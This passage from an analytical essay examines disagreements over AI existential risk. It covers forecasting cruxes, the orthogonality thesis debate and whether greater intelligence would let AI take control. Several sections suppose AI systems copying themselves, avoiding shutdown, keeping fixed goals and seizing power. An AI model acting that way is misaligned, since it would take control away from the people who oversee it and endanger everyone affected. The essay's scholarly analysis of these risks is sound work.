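This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. Of these conclusions, 76% relied on at least one unstated premise. The models sorted premises into the five kinds that step 6 of the procedure uses. The table's first column of figures covers every topic, and the other two cover disputes about existential risk.

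| Kind of premise | Left unstated | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definition | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Value | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |

To get the last column, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real conflicts and searched those for premises that contradict each other. A root disagreement is one that doesn't depend on any other disagreement in the pair.

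The last two columns would match if opponents were equally likely to disagree about any premise. They disagree about forecasts and causes much more often than that, and about facts much less. Guests state nearly all their forecasts, so those disputes are already explicit. Guests leave values unstated most often, but opponents seldom disagree about values on this topic. Unstated causal premises are therefore the most promising to look for, since guests leave out about a third of their causal premises and opponents disagree about causes more than anything else.

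An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* sorted premises into four kinds, without a separate kind for forecasts. Combining facts and forecasts would have hidden much of this pattern, because together they make up 49% of the premises and 45% of the root disagreements. The pattern also varies by topic. In disputes about AI companions, values account for about 30% of root disagreements, because people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine is worth having.

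Two doctoral students checked the extraction on thirty of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. This shows that the models represented the summaries fairly, but the students didn't check the summaries themselves or the comparison of opponents, where the models agreed less. On existential risk, the first two models had both found 74% of the conflicts in the final list, and they had tied only 60% to exactly the same premises.

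The method may also miss disagreements about definitions, because it looks for contradictory claims about the same thing, and two people who mean different things by "intelligence" may not contradict each other. The 4% in the table is therefore weak evidence that definitions don't matter. The guests on one podcast also may not be typical of the whole debate.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One comparison is between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually, so engineers can start with a system as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go. He also argues that many groups will build AI, so people can use good systems against rogue ones. He says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs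 throughout history, and that jet engines became safe through decades of refinement.

Yampolskiy concludes that guaranteeing permanent safety is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even while modifying itself, and an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The models supplied one unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely.

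The models found seven disagreements between the two and classed three as roots:

1. Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? (forecast)
2. Can good AI systems make the failures of rogue ones recoverable? (cause)
3. Does the history of countermeasures apply to a risk that allows no second chance? (fact)

They traced the other four to the first question. One of those four is about guardrails. LeCun thinks engineers can build in a rule such as "obey humans", while Yampolskiy thinks no method can fully verify that a system will follow it.

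These three questions are much easier to investigate than two long interviews, but the two conclusions being compared don't clearly contradict each other, because people can manage a risk without any guarantee of permanent safety. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, it comes to about 1% over ten years, which some people would call manageable, but 63% over a thousand years. To show that the lack of a guarantee makes catastrophe likely, Yampolskiy needs a further premise, for example that the yearly chance won't keep shrinking.

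The argument about guardrails also probably doesn't depend on how gradual progress is. Yampolskiy bases it on the claim that verification never reaches complete certainty, which would be just as true if progress were slow. If so, agreeing that AI will improve gradually would not settle the argument, and it should count as a root.

The models listed fifteen premises for LeCun and marked none of them as unstated. But the argument from history needs at least one more premise, that the countermeasure will arrive before the first irreversible failure. Seat belts became common decades after cars did. People died in crashes in the meantime, but the delay didn't threaten humanity's survival.

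The models missed a similar premise in Andreessen's argument. Andreessen says that existential-risk arguments contradict themselves because they involve an AI capable enough to destroy the world but limited enough to go wrong through software bugs or blind rule-following. The models added the premise that a contradictory argument can't be sound science, which hardly anyone would dispute. Andreessen needs the premise that a very capable system can't blindly pursue a foolish aim, which anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will reject. A model's list of unstated premises is therefore a starting point, and it's also worth looking for a counterexample to each argument.

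### Asking opponents what would change their minds

People can also answer questions that their texts leave open. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist, says that many policy debates assume the risks are big enough to matter, but that people very rarely say what they believe at the outset. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger works, asked for those beliefs directly in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025.

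The project had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and two experts. In a tournament the year before, all eleven had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were specialists in AI safety and related research, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

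By the end, the median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and risen from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of this small convergence came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

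Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics had already taken part in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments and had still given low forecasts, so the researchers had in effect selected people whom the usual arguments don't move. Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them, and about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

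The forecasts also depend on a narrow definition of "existential catastrophe". It means either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, there are fewer than a million people or the world economy is below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left eight billion people living comfortably wouldn't count, although Carlsmith's argument would treat it as a catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think a takeover was more likely to leave people alive. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how likely Carlsmith's conclusion is.

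### Measuring how much a question matters

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would be settled by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then ranked the questions on two measures.

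Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own belief. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The participant has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to average out to the present forecast:

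0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they didn't, the participant would expect to change their mind in a particular direction and should do so already. The expected size of the change is:

0.2 × (25 − 6.2) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 25) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

For comparison, imagine an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. It would move the participant to 100% or 0%, an expected change of 37.5 points, so the crux seems to be worth a fifth as much as the oracle. But Rosenberg and colleagues describe questions like this one as only 5–10% as informative as the oracle. Measuring uncertainty in bits gives a figure in that range. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about it is:

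H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. With U for the catastrophe and C for the crux, the value of information is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty once the answer is known:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

In the example, the crux reduces uncertainty from 0.811 bits to an average of 0.769, or by about 5%, while the oracle would remove all of it. The same crux therefore scores a fifth as high as the oracle on one scale and a twentieth as high on the other, so a figure like "5% as informative" is hard to interpret without its scale. Variance-based measures use a third scale, and people usually apply them to the inputs of numerical models.

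An alarming event can have no value of information. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published code, Eve sees a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Eve's forecast of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not the attack happened, so learning about the attack would not change it. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flag" for an event that would change someone's mind dramatically, however unlikely it is. A red flag that is unlikely enough has a low value of information.

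Value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question would narrow or widen the gap between two people, on average. If A and B are their forecasts, and c is the chance that the crux happens, it is:

|A − B| − [c × |A₁ − B₁| + (1 − c) × |A₀ − B₀|]

A₁ and B₁ are the forecasts they would make if the crux happened, and A₀ and B₀ are the ones they would make if it didn't. A positive result means learning whether the crux happened should bring their forecasts closer together.

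One of the best cruxes by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations and not just theory. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

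### Why one crux closes so little of the gap

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Learning whether a crux happened can change one person's forecast a lot without, on average, bringing it closer to another person's. Suppose the concerned participant in the example, at 25%, is paired with a sceptic who would stay at 1% whether or not the crux happened. The gap between them is now 24 points. It would shrink to 5.2 points if the crux happened and grow to 28.7 if it didn't. With a 20% chance of the crux happening, the average gap would still be 24 points.

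The same is true of any crux to which both people assign the same probability. Each person's present forecast equals the forecast they expect to make, on average, after learning the answer, so the gap between them can't shrink on average. A question can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely its answers are.

Suppose instead that the concerned participant thinks a dangerous ability is 90% likely to appear by 2030, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 27% if it did and 7% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks the ability is only 10% likely to appear, and would put the risk at 5.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them would then fall from 24 points to 21.5 if the ability appeared and to 6.5 if it didn't. Questions like this may be scarce, since experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term AI developments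 but still disagreed about extinction.

Sceptics with low forecasts should also expect those forecasts to change little in percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it above 1%, because that possibility alone would put their present forecast above 0.1%. Even a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, would narrow the gap by only 0.9 percentage points.

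Rosenberg and colleagues suggest other explanations. Seventy years of possible events remain after 2030, and better questions may exist. People may read the same question differently. If an AI "resists being shut down", a concerned person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that only technically counts. The wording of the criteria can add to the confusion. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others because it would take a team of human engineers. Participants also never forecast what they would think if several cruxes happened together, so the 5% doesn't show how much a combination would explain.

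Both measures also rely on single probabilities, which can hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may have a similarly wide range in mind, and a calculation based on 25% leaves out the rest of that range.

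### What drives the disagreement in the long run

Since the short-term questions explained so little, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked further ahead. They identified four important expectations on which the groups differ:

1. how long it will take until AI is far more capable than people in all relevant domains
2. how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
3. whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
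4. how well society will respond to the dangers

Both groups think powerful AI is likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work. But some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

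Much of the gap depends on the words "by 2100". Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They agree less than these figures suggest, because the outcomes include a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being as well as extinction. Two people could give the same total while one had extinction mainly in mind and the other widespread misery.

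The groups also had different assumptions about what normally happens. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. One concerned participant summed up an argument on each side as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that each outcome needs many things to happen together. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening, so either side can make the other's outcome look unlikely by dividing it into steps. Both arguments rely on an unstated premise about what happens if the steps fail.

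The groups also disagreed about evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. *Why They Disagree* counts disputes about what is good evidence as disagreements about values, so some of the 11% in its table may be unrelated to what people want. Participants also rely on one another. In each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds, so a participant's written reasons may not be the whole basis of their forecast.

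Most of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, but some forecasts from the earlier tournament can now be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records so far give little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

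Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one question. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and AFP reported in July 2026 that two had scored 100%. This is some evidence against the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, but participants in the 2023 project didn't treat progress in most AI abilities as a strong crux. A sceptic could accept that AI is improving faster than forecasters expected and still doubt that it will want to kill everyone, or that it could.

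## Whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout

Consider the argument "anyone who sells drugs should go to prison, and the pharmacist sells drugs, so the pharmacist should go to prison". No premise seems to be missing. The fault is in the word "drugs", which has to mean illegal narcotics for the first premise to be plausible and medicines for the second to be true. Searching for gaps may not reveal a fault like this, so an argument's key words need a test of their own:

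1. Underline the key word wherever it occurs, including inside longer words such as "superintelligence" and behind synonyms such as "smarter".
2. Choose a definition, preferably the author's own.
3. Put the definition in place of the word at every occurrence.
4. Check that each premise is still plausible and that the author's reasons still support it.
5. If a premise fails, try another definition.

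The argument passes if a single definition makes all the premises plausible. The pharmacist argument fails because each definition of "drugs" makes one premise plausible and the other implausible.

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes a related method, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two people still disagree. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree on all the facts about Pluto, so without the word "planet" they have nothing left to argue about. If two people stop saying "intelligence" and still disagree about whether an AI system could seize a power grid, their disagreement is about more than the word.

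### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and it would be beyond human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both of its premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues for this thesis and defines "intelligence" as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which Müller and Cannon call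 instrumental intelligence.

Müller and Cannon try each definition of intelligence in both premises. If intelligence means general intelligence, the second premise is that an agent could surpass people in virtually every domain and still have any goal at all. But ethics is one of those domains. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and they see no reason why a far more intelligent agent couldn't do the same.

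Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Go programs are already far better than people at reaching their one goal, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to work out that it could bribe its opponent, or that a power cut would make it lose. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. A system that can think as broadly as the general should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual story, the system can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

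### Whether one definition can serve both premises

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. Suppose an AI system that wants only to make paperclips considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal, and offer a huge number of them if it does. The first AI would then switch, but for the sake of paperclips.

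Readers who discussed the paper online with Müller and Cannon made similar points. One granted that a superintelligence could have most of the ethical thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list, but asked why knowing that something is wrong would change the system's behavior. The orthogonality thesis is about an agent's goals, not its beliefs about ethics. Others doubted that reflection leads everyone to the same values. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become much more intelligent without either changing sides. If so, an AI that revises its goals could be more dangerous than one that doesn't, because people couldn't predict its future goals from its present ones.

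Müller and Cannon answered that they assumed the results of reflection are not random, and wondered whether the standard argument has a hidden premise about morality. Häggström's paper supplies one. High intelligence would guarantee good behaviour only if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If they all hold, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend, and Häggström admits that part of his reply is circular because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality might require as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are an inefficient way to produce it.

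Bostrom had tried to keep the thesis independent of this dispute. He argued that even if moral facts motivate every fully rational agent, an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

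A single definition does seem to work for both premises. Müller and Cannon themselves quote one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, the first premise is that people may well build systems far better than humans at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and that these systems would be beyond human control. The second is that almost any degree of this ability can go with almost any goal. Both are disputable, but neither is absurd in the way that "anyone who sells medicines should go to prison" is.

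Müller and Cannon argue against this combination by moving from thinking broadly to questioning one's final goal, but a system could think broadly without such questioning changing anything. A company's strategist may consider the law, the weather and customers' psychology, and even wonder whether profit matters, and then go back to pursuing it. So the argument for catastrophe isn't invalid in the way they claim, but it does need the premise that reflection won't reliably lead an AI to goals that are safe for people.

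### How much the orthogonality thesis supports

The word "can" in the orthogonality thesis matters as much as the word "intelligence". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that arguments like Bostrom's show only that logic and physics rule out almost no combination of intelligence and motivation. A combination can be possible but very unlikely, like shuffling a deck of cards into perfect order.

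That is enough for a weak conclusion. Häggström reads "poses an existential risk" as the claim that the probability isn't zero, although his own estimate, based on a much longer argument, is around 10% over the next century. Concluding that catastrophe is likely requires a further premise about which goals real methods of building AI tend to produce. One reader also pointed out that the first premise of Müller and Cannon's paper is that superintelligent AI *would* be beyond human control, when most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* be. Müller and Cannon accepted the correction.

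In *General Purpose Intelligence*, one of the fullest defences of the thesis, Armstrong first concedes that it's false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. Apart from goals like these, Armstrong argues, high intelligence constrains an agent's possible goals very little. This is trivially true of a design that stores its goal as a separate component, because engineers could swap in a different goal. Neural networks aren't usually built this way, so Armstrong needs other arguments for them. One is that human goals already vary enormously, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and that people who could build human-level AI could probably give it any of these.

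*Orthogonality is expensive* questions whether goals and abilities can be separated so easily in practice. A system that could pursue any goal equally well would require far too many resources to build, so real systems will be better suited to some goals than to others. The possibility that Armstrong defends remains open, but evidence about trained systems matters more than the thesis itself to anyone estimating a probability. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon similarly wrote that anyone who relies on instrumental intelligence owes an explanation of what it would be in the machines people are actually creating, and that the theory of rational choice doesn't provide one.

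### Ranks, distances and ratios

Even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout an argument, it may not refer to a quantity. Claims about amounts of intelligence come in three strengths. The weakest is that people can rank systems by intelligence. A stronger claim is that the distances between systems have meaning, as they do for temperature in Celsius, where the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°. The strongest is that ratios have meaning, as they do for weight. Ratios of Celsius temperatures don't, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. "A thousand times smarter than a human" makes sense only if the strongest claim is true.

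Even ranking systems by intelligence can be difficult. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, and system B scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, B has the higher average, 70 to 65. If mathematics counts three times as much as writing, A has the higher average, 77.5 to 65. Häggström avoids the problem by saying that an agent becomes more intelligent only when it gets better at something without getting worse at anything else. By that rule, neither A nor B is more intelligent than the other.

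A system that outperformed the best human at every ability would be smarter than humans however we weighted the abilities. Kevin Kelly therefore goes too far when he concludes in an essay that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence isn't a single dimension. But if a system is far ahead of humans in some abilities and behind in others, whether it counts as smarter depends on how we weight them.

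People also disagree about what to rank. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities. A model that needed a million textbooks to pass an exam could then rank below a student who passed after reading ten, even if the model got the higher mark.

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a single number by adding up an agent's performance in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. How simple an environment is depends on which computer one uses to describe it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that changing this computer can make AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, perform arbitrarily well or badly. That is a serious problem for a universal score. The paper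 also claims to refute the orthogonality thesis, on the grounds that intelligence depends on an agent's embodiment. But that dependence doesn't by itself tie intelligence to particular goals, just as climbers' dependence on their hands doesn't determine which summits they want to reach.

### The same progress on two scales

Suppose everyone agreed on the ranking. People could still attach different numbers to it, and Ord shows how much depends on the choice. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the model behind these ratings gives each player a strength S. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The rating is a logarithm of strength:

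Elo = 400 × log₁₀(S) + constant

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. If a program gains 100 points every year, its Elo rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year, or tenfold every four years. People who disagree about whether chess programs are improving exponentially or only linearly may therefore be describing the same games.

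Diminishing returns can disappear in the same way. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 200 Elo points. Returns measured in Elo points then diminish, because each further 200 points takes twice as much extra computing power as the last. But 200 points multiply strength by about 3.2, so each doubling of computing power more than triples strength, and returns measured in strength increase.

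Ord's other example concerns infinity. If every task takes an hour and the system succeeds with probability p, the average working time between failures is:

1 / (1 − p) hours

The time between failures is 10 hours at 90% accuracy, 100 hours at 99%, 1,000 hours at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. A graph of this time rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, while a graph of accuracy simply stops at 100%. Ord calls an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics.

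METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It behaves somewhat like the time between failures and has grown at least exponentially in recent years. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

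### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on any reasonable scale and others depend on which one a person picks:

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
| --- | --- |
| This system is better than every human at a named task | Yes, on any scale that keeps the ranking |
| Capability will pass the level of a given system by 2030 | Yes, on any scale that keeps the ranking |
| Capability will grow without limit before some date | Yes if the new scale is a logarithm of the old one, no if it has a top, as accuracy does |
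| Progress is linear, exponential or faster than exponential | No |
| Each improvement brings a smaller gain than the last | No |
| The system is a thousand times as intelligent as a human | No, unless ratios have meaning |

The argument from power-seeking mostly relies on conclusions of the kind in the first two rows. It depends on AI systems passing certain levels of ability, whatever numbers anyone gives those levels.

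The argument from rapid progress relies more on intelligence having a scale. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence compares an AI's lead over people with people's lead over mice, which makes sense only if differences in intelligence have sizes that can be compared. The proportionality thesis, as Bales and colleagues write it, requires meaningful ratios. The sceptical reply that each gain might be half the last requires them too, so a critic who says that intelligence has no scale can't also say that returns to intelligence diminish.

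Both sides can avoid the measurement problem by choosing a quantity with a natural unit. "A thousand times smarter" might mean a thousand times as fast, or a thousand copies working at once. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion measure how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Ord accepts that this avoids the problem, but points out that they then model growth in efficiency. A system with unlimited computing power might still fail at tasks that nobody knows how to train it for, so an argument from growing efficiency to superintelligence also needs the premise that efficiency leads to competence at such tasks.

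Another solution is to use dates and tasks, for example "within six months of matching the best human programmers, AI systems will design better computer chips than any company can". This claim is still about speed, but it doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

### Mueller's objection to general intelligence

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech (not the Vincent Müller who wrote with Cannon), rejects the idea of general machine intelligence. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls it an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the article, lists the fallacies Mueller finds in doom scenarios. These include the belief that a machine could have the limitless, all-purpose intelligence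 that people supposedly have, and the attribution of human-like goals, desires and an urge to survive to machines. Mueller also argues against the assumption that superior intelligence brings power, though that is a separate question from what "intelligence" means.

Defenders can answer the first charge by dropping the word. The argument might then go like this:

1. AI systems will become better than the people and organisations opposing them at writing software, breaking into computers, persuading people, making money and planning.
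2. Some of these systems will use those abilities to gain control that nobody meant to give them.
3. Those abilities are enough to take control from humanity permanently.

This argument doesn't require intelligence to be one thing or to have no limits. Someone can accept everything Mueller says about general intelligence and still believe all three premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of the listed abilities machines will lack, or why those abilities aren't enough. Armstrong's definition of human-level AI already works this way, requiring only that a system do each task at least as well as an average person.

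The charge of anthropomorphism has a similar answer. Armstrong says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A system that ends up making ice cream wherever it starts has making ice cream as one of its goals, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense. Staying switched on can also be useful to a system that doesn't fear death. Bostrom's 2012 paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism, and he argues for the orthogonality thesis partly on the grounds that an artificial mind needn't share any human motive, including kindness. The objection also applies to Müller and Cannon, who expect a superintelligence to reconsider its goals largely because people do.

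But Mueller's charge still partly applies to the second premise. Only evidence about how real AI systems behave, not a behavioural definition of "goal", can show that they will persistently pursue the same outcome across very different situations.

If intelligence were one quantity, progress in mathematics would be a reason to expect progress in persuasion, because both would depend on it. An argument that replaces "intelligence" with a list of abilities loses this reason, so it needs a new premise, that the abilities AI systems are gaining now will lead to the others on the list.

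AI systems in late 2026 give some support to this premise. The same general-purpose models write software, do advanced mathematics, hold conversations and carry out long tasks on a computer. Ord's August 2026 paper gives minor examples of AI already doing part of AI research, such as helping to write code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. If Mueller means that machine abilities stay confined to narrow tasks, these examples are hard to explain.

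These models are also uneven. Ord mentions continual learning, learning from few examples and creativity as skills that a system could lack even with a perfect score on current tests. He suggests the gaps might last because much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and performance may level off where no such check exists. On the list above, breaking into computers is easy to check because the attack either works or fails, but a plan that takes ten years to carry out is much harder to check.

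Uneven abilities don't settle the argument for either side. A system that isn't creative could still be dangerous if breaking into computers were enough to do serious harm. If taking control required long-term planning, a system that couldn't plan that way could be harmless even if it were brilliant at mathematics. Researchers can investigate the new premise directly by training a model only on problems with checkable answers and measuring whether it also gets better at persuasion, negotiation and long-term planning.

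## Whether more intelligence brings decisive power

Even if AI systems become better than any person at programming, persuasion, making money and planning, the argument for catastrophe still depends on those abilities being enough to take control from humanity, a step people often skip. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises a book by Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and others, which assumes that AI will be decisive in politics because it can "out-think, out-maneuver, and out-fight human beings". But an AI that can out-think people won't necessarily be able to out-fight them, because fighting also takes weapons and fuel.

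Stated exactly, the premise is that beyond the human level, further cognitive ability still brings enough real-world advantage to overcome humans acting together. The opponent is therefore not one person but governments, companies and armies, which will have AI tools of their own. The premise combines three claims:

1. Returns to intelligence don't flatten out near the human level.
2. AI systems can get round shortages of other things, such as experiments, data, machines, cooperation and time.
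3. Defenders don't gain as much from AI as attackers do.

Returns to intelligence measure how much more an agent can achieve for a given gain in cognitive ability. Bostrom distinguishes systems that think better than people, systems that think faster, and systems that work in huge numbers. The first claim could therefore hold because of speed or numbers, even if better thinking stopped helping. It also needn't hold in every domain. If AI systems could take control through cyberattacks alone, they wouldn't also need to be better than people at predicting elections.

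### Chimpanzees, brains and copies

The most familiar support for the premise is that humans dominate other animals. Carlsmith considers the comparison with chimpanzees far from conclusive, and one difficulty is that people disagree about where human power comes from. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman write that passing on knowledge arguably matters more than the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee brain. Human brains have hardly changed since people were hunter-gatherers, yet the scientific revolution led to a roughly 10,000-fold increase in economic output. Newton went further than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence.

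This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't make AI much less worrying. A chimpanzee would gain nothing from a library, so humans needed a certain level of intelligence before accumulated knowledge could make them powerful. AI systems can also draw on that knowledge, since they learn from a large share of what people have written. If power comes from knowledge and tools, the important question is who will control them.

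Barak and Edelman also doubt that a second leap is coming. Simple computing devices can do only some tasks, but any machine above a certain threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold and that resources, not individual intelligence, have limited humanity ever since. But machines that can run the same programs may differ enormously in speed. A chess program running on a new laptop will win nearly every timed game against the same program running on a home computer from the 1980s.

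A second argument for the premise is that brains have limits that machines don't share. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes several. A larger brain uses more energy, gives off more heat, and has to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would allow faster communication, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which they start firing at random. Evolution also selected for likeability, because well-liked people can benefit from the intelligence of others in their group.

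This answers the writer Kevin Kelly, who asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum level of intelligence. But it gives little support to the claim that exceeding human intelligence would bring an advantage. Other limits can cancel the benefit, just as a traffic jam keeps a sports car from arriving sooner than a family car. The essay explicitly assumes that the AI already has the materials it needs, so it doesn't address how the AI would obtain them.

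The advantages of speed and copying are easier to quantify. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A reader of The Argument expects "millions of digital Einsteins". Someone who wrote to the political commentator Richard Hanania imagined an AI a million times faster than a person, for which each second would last eleven days.

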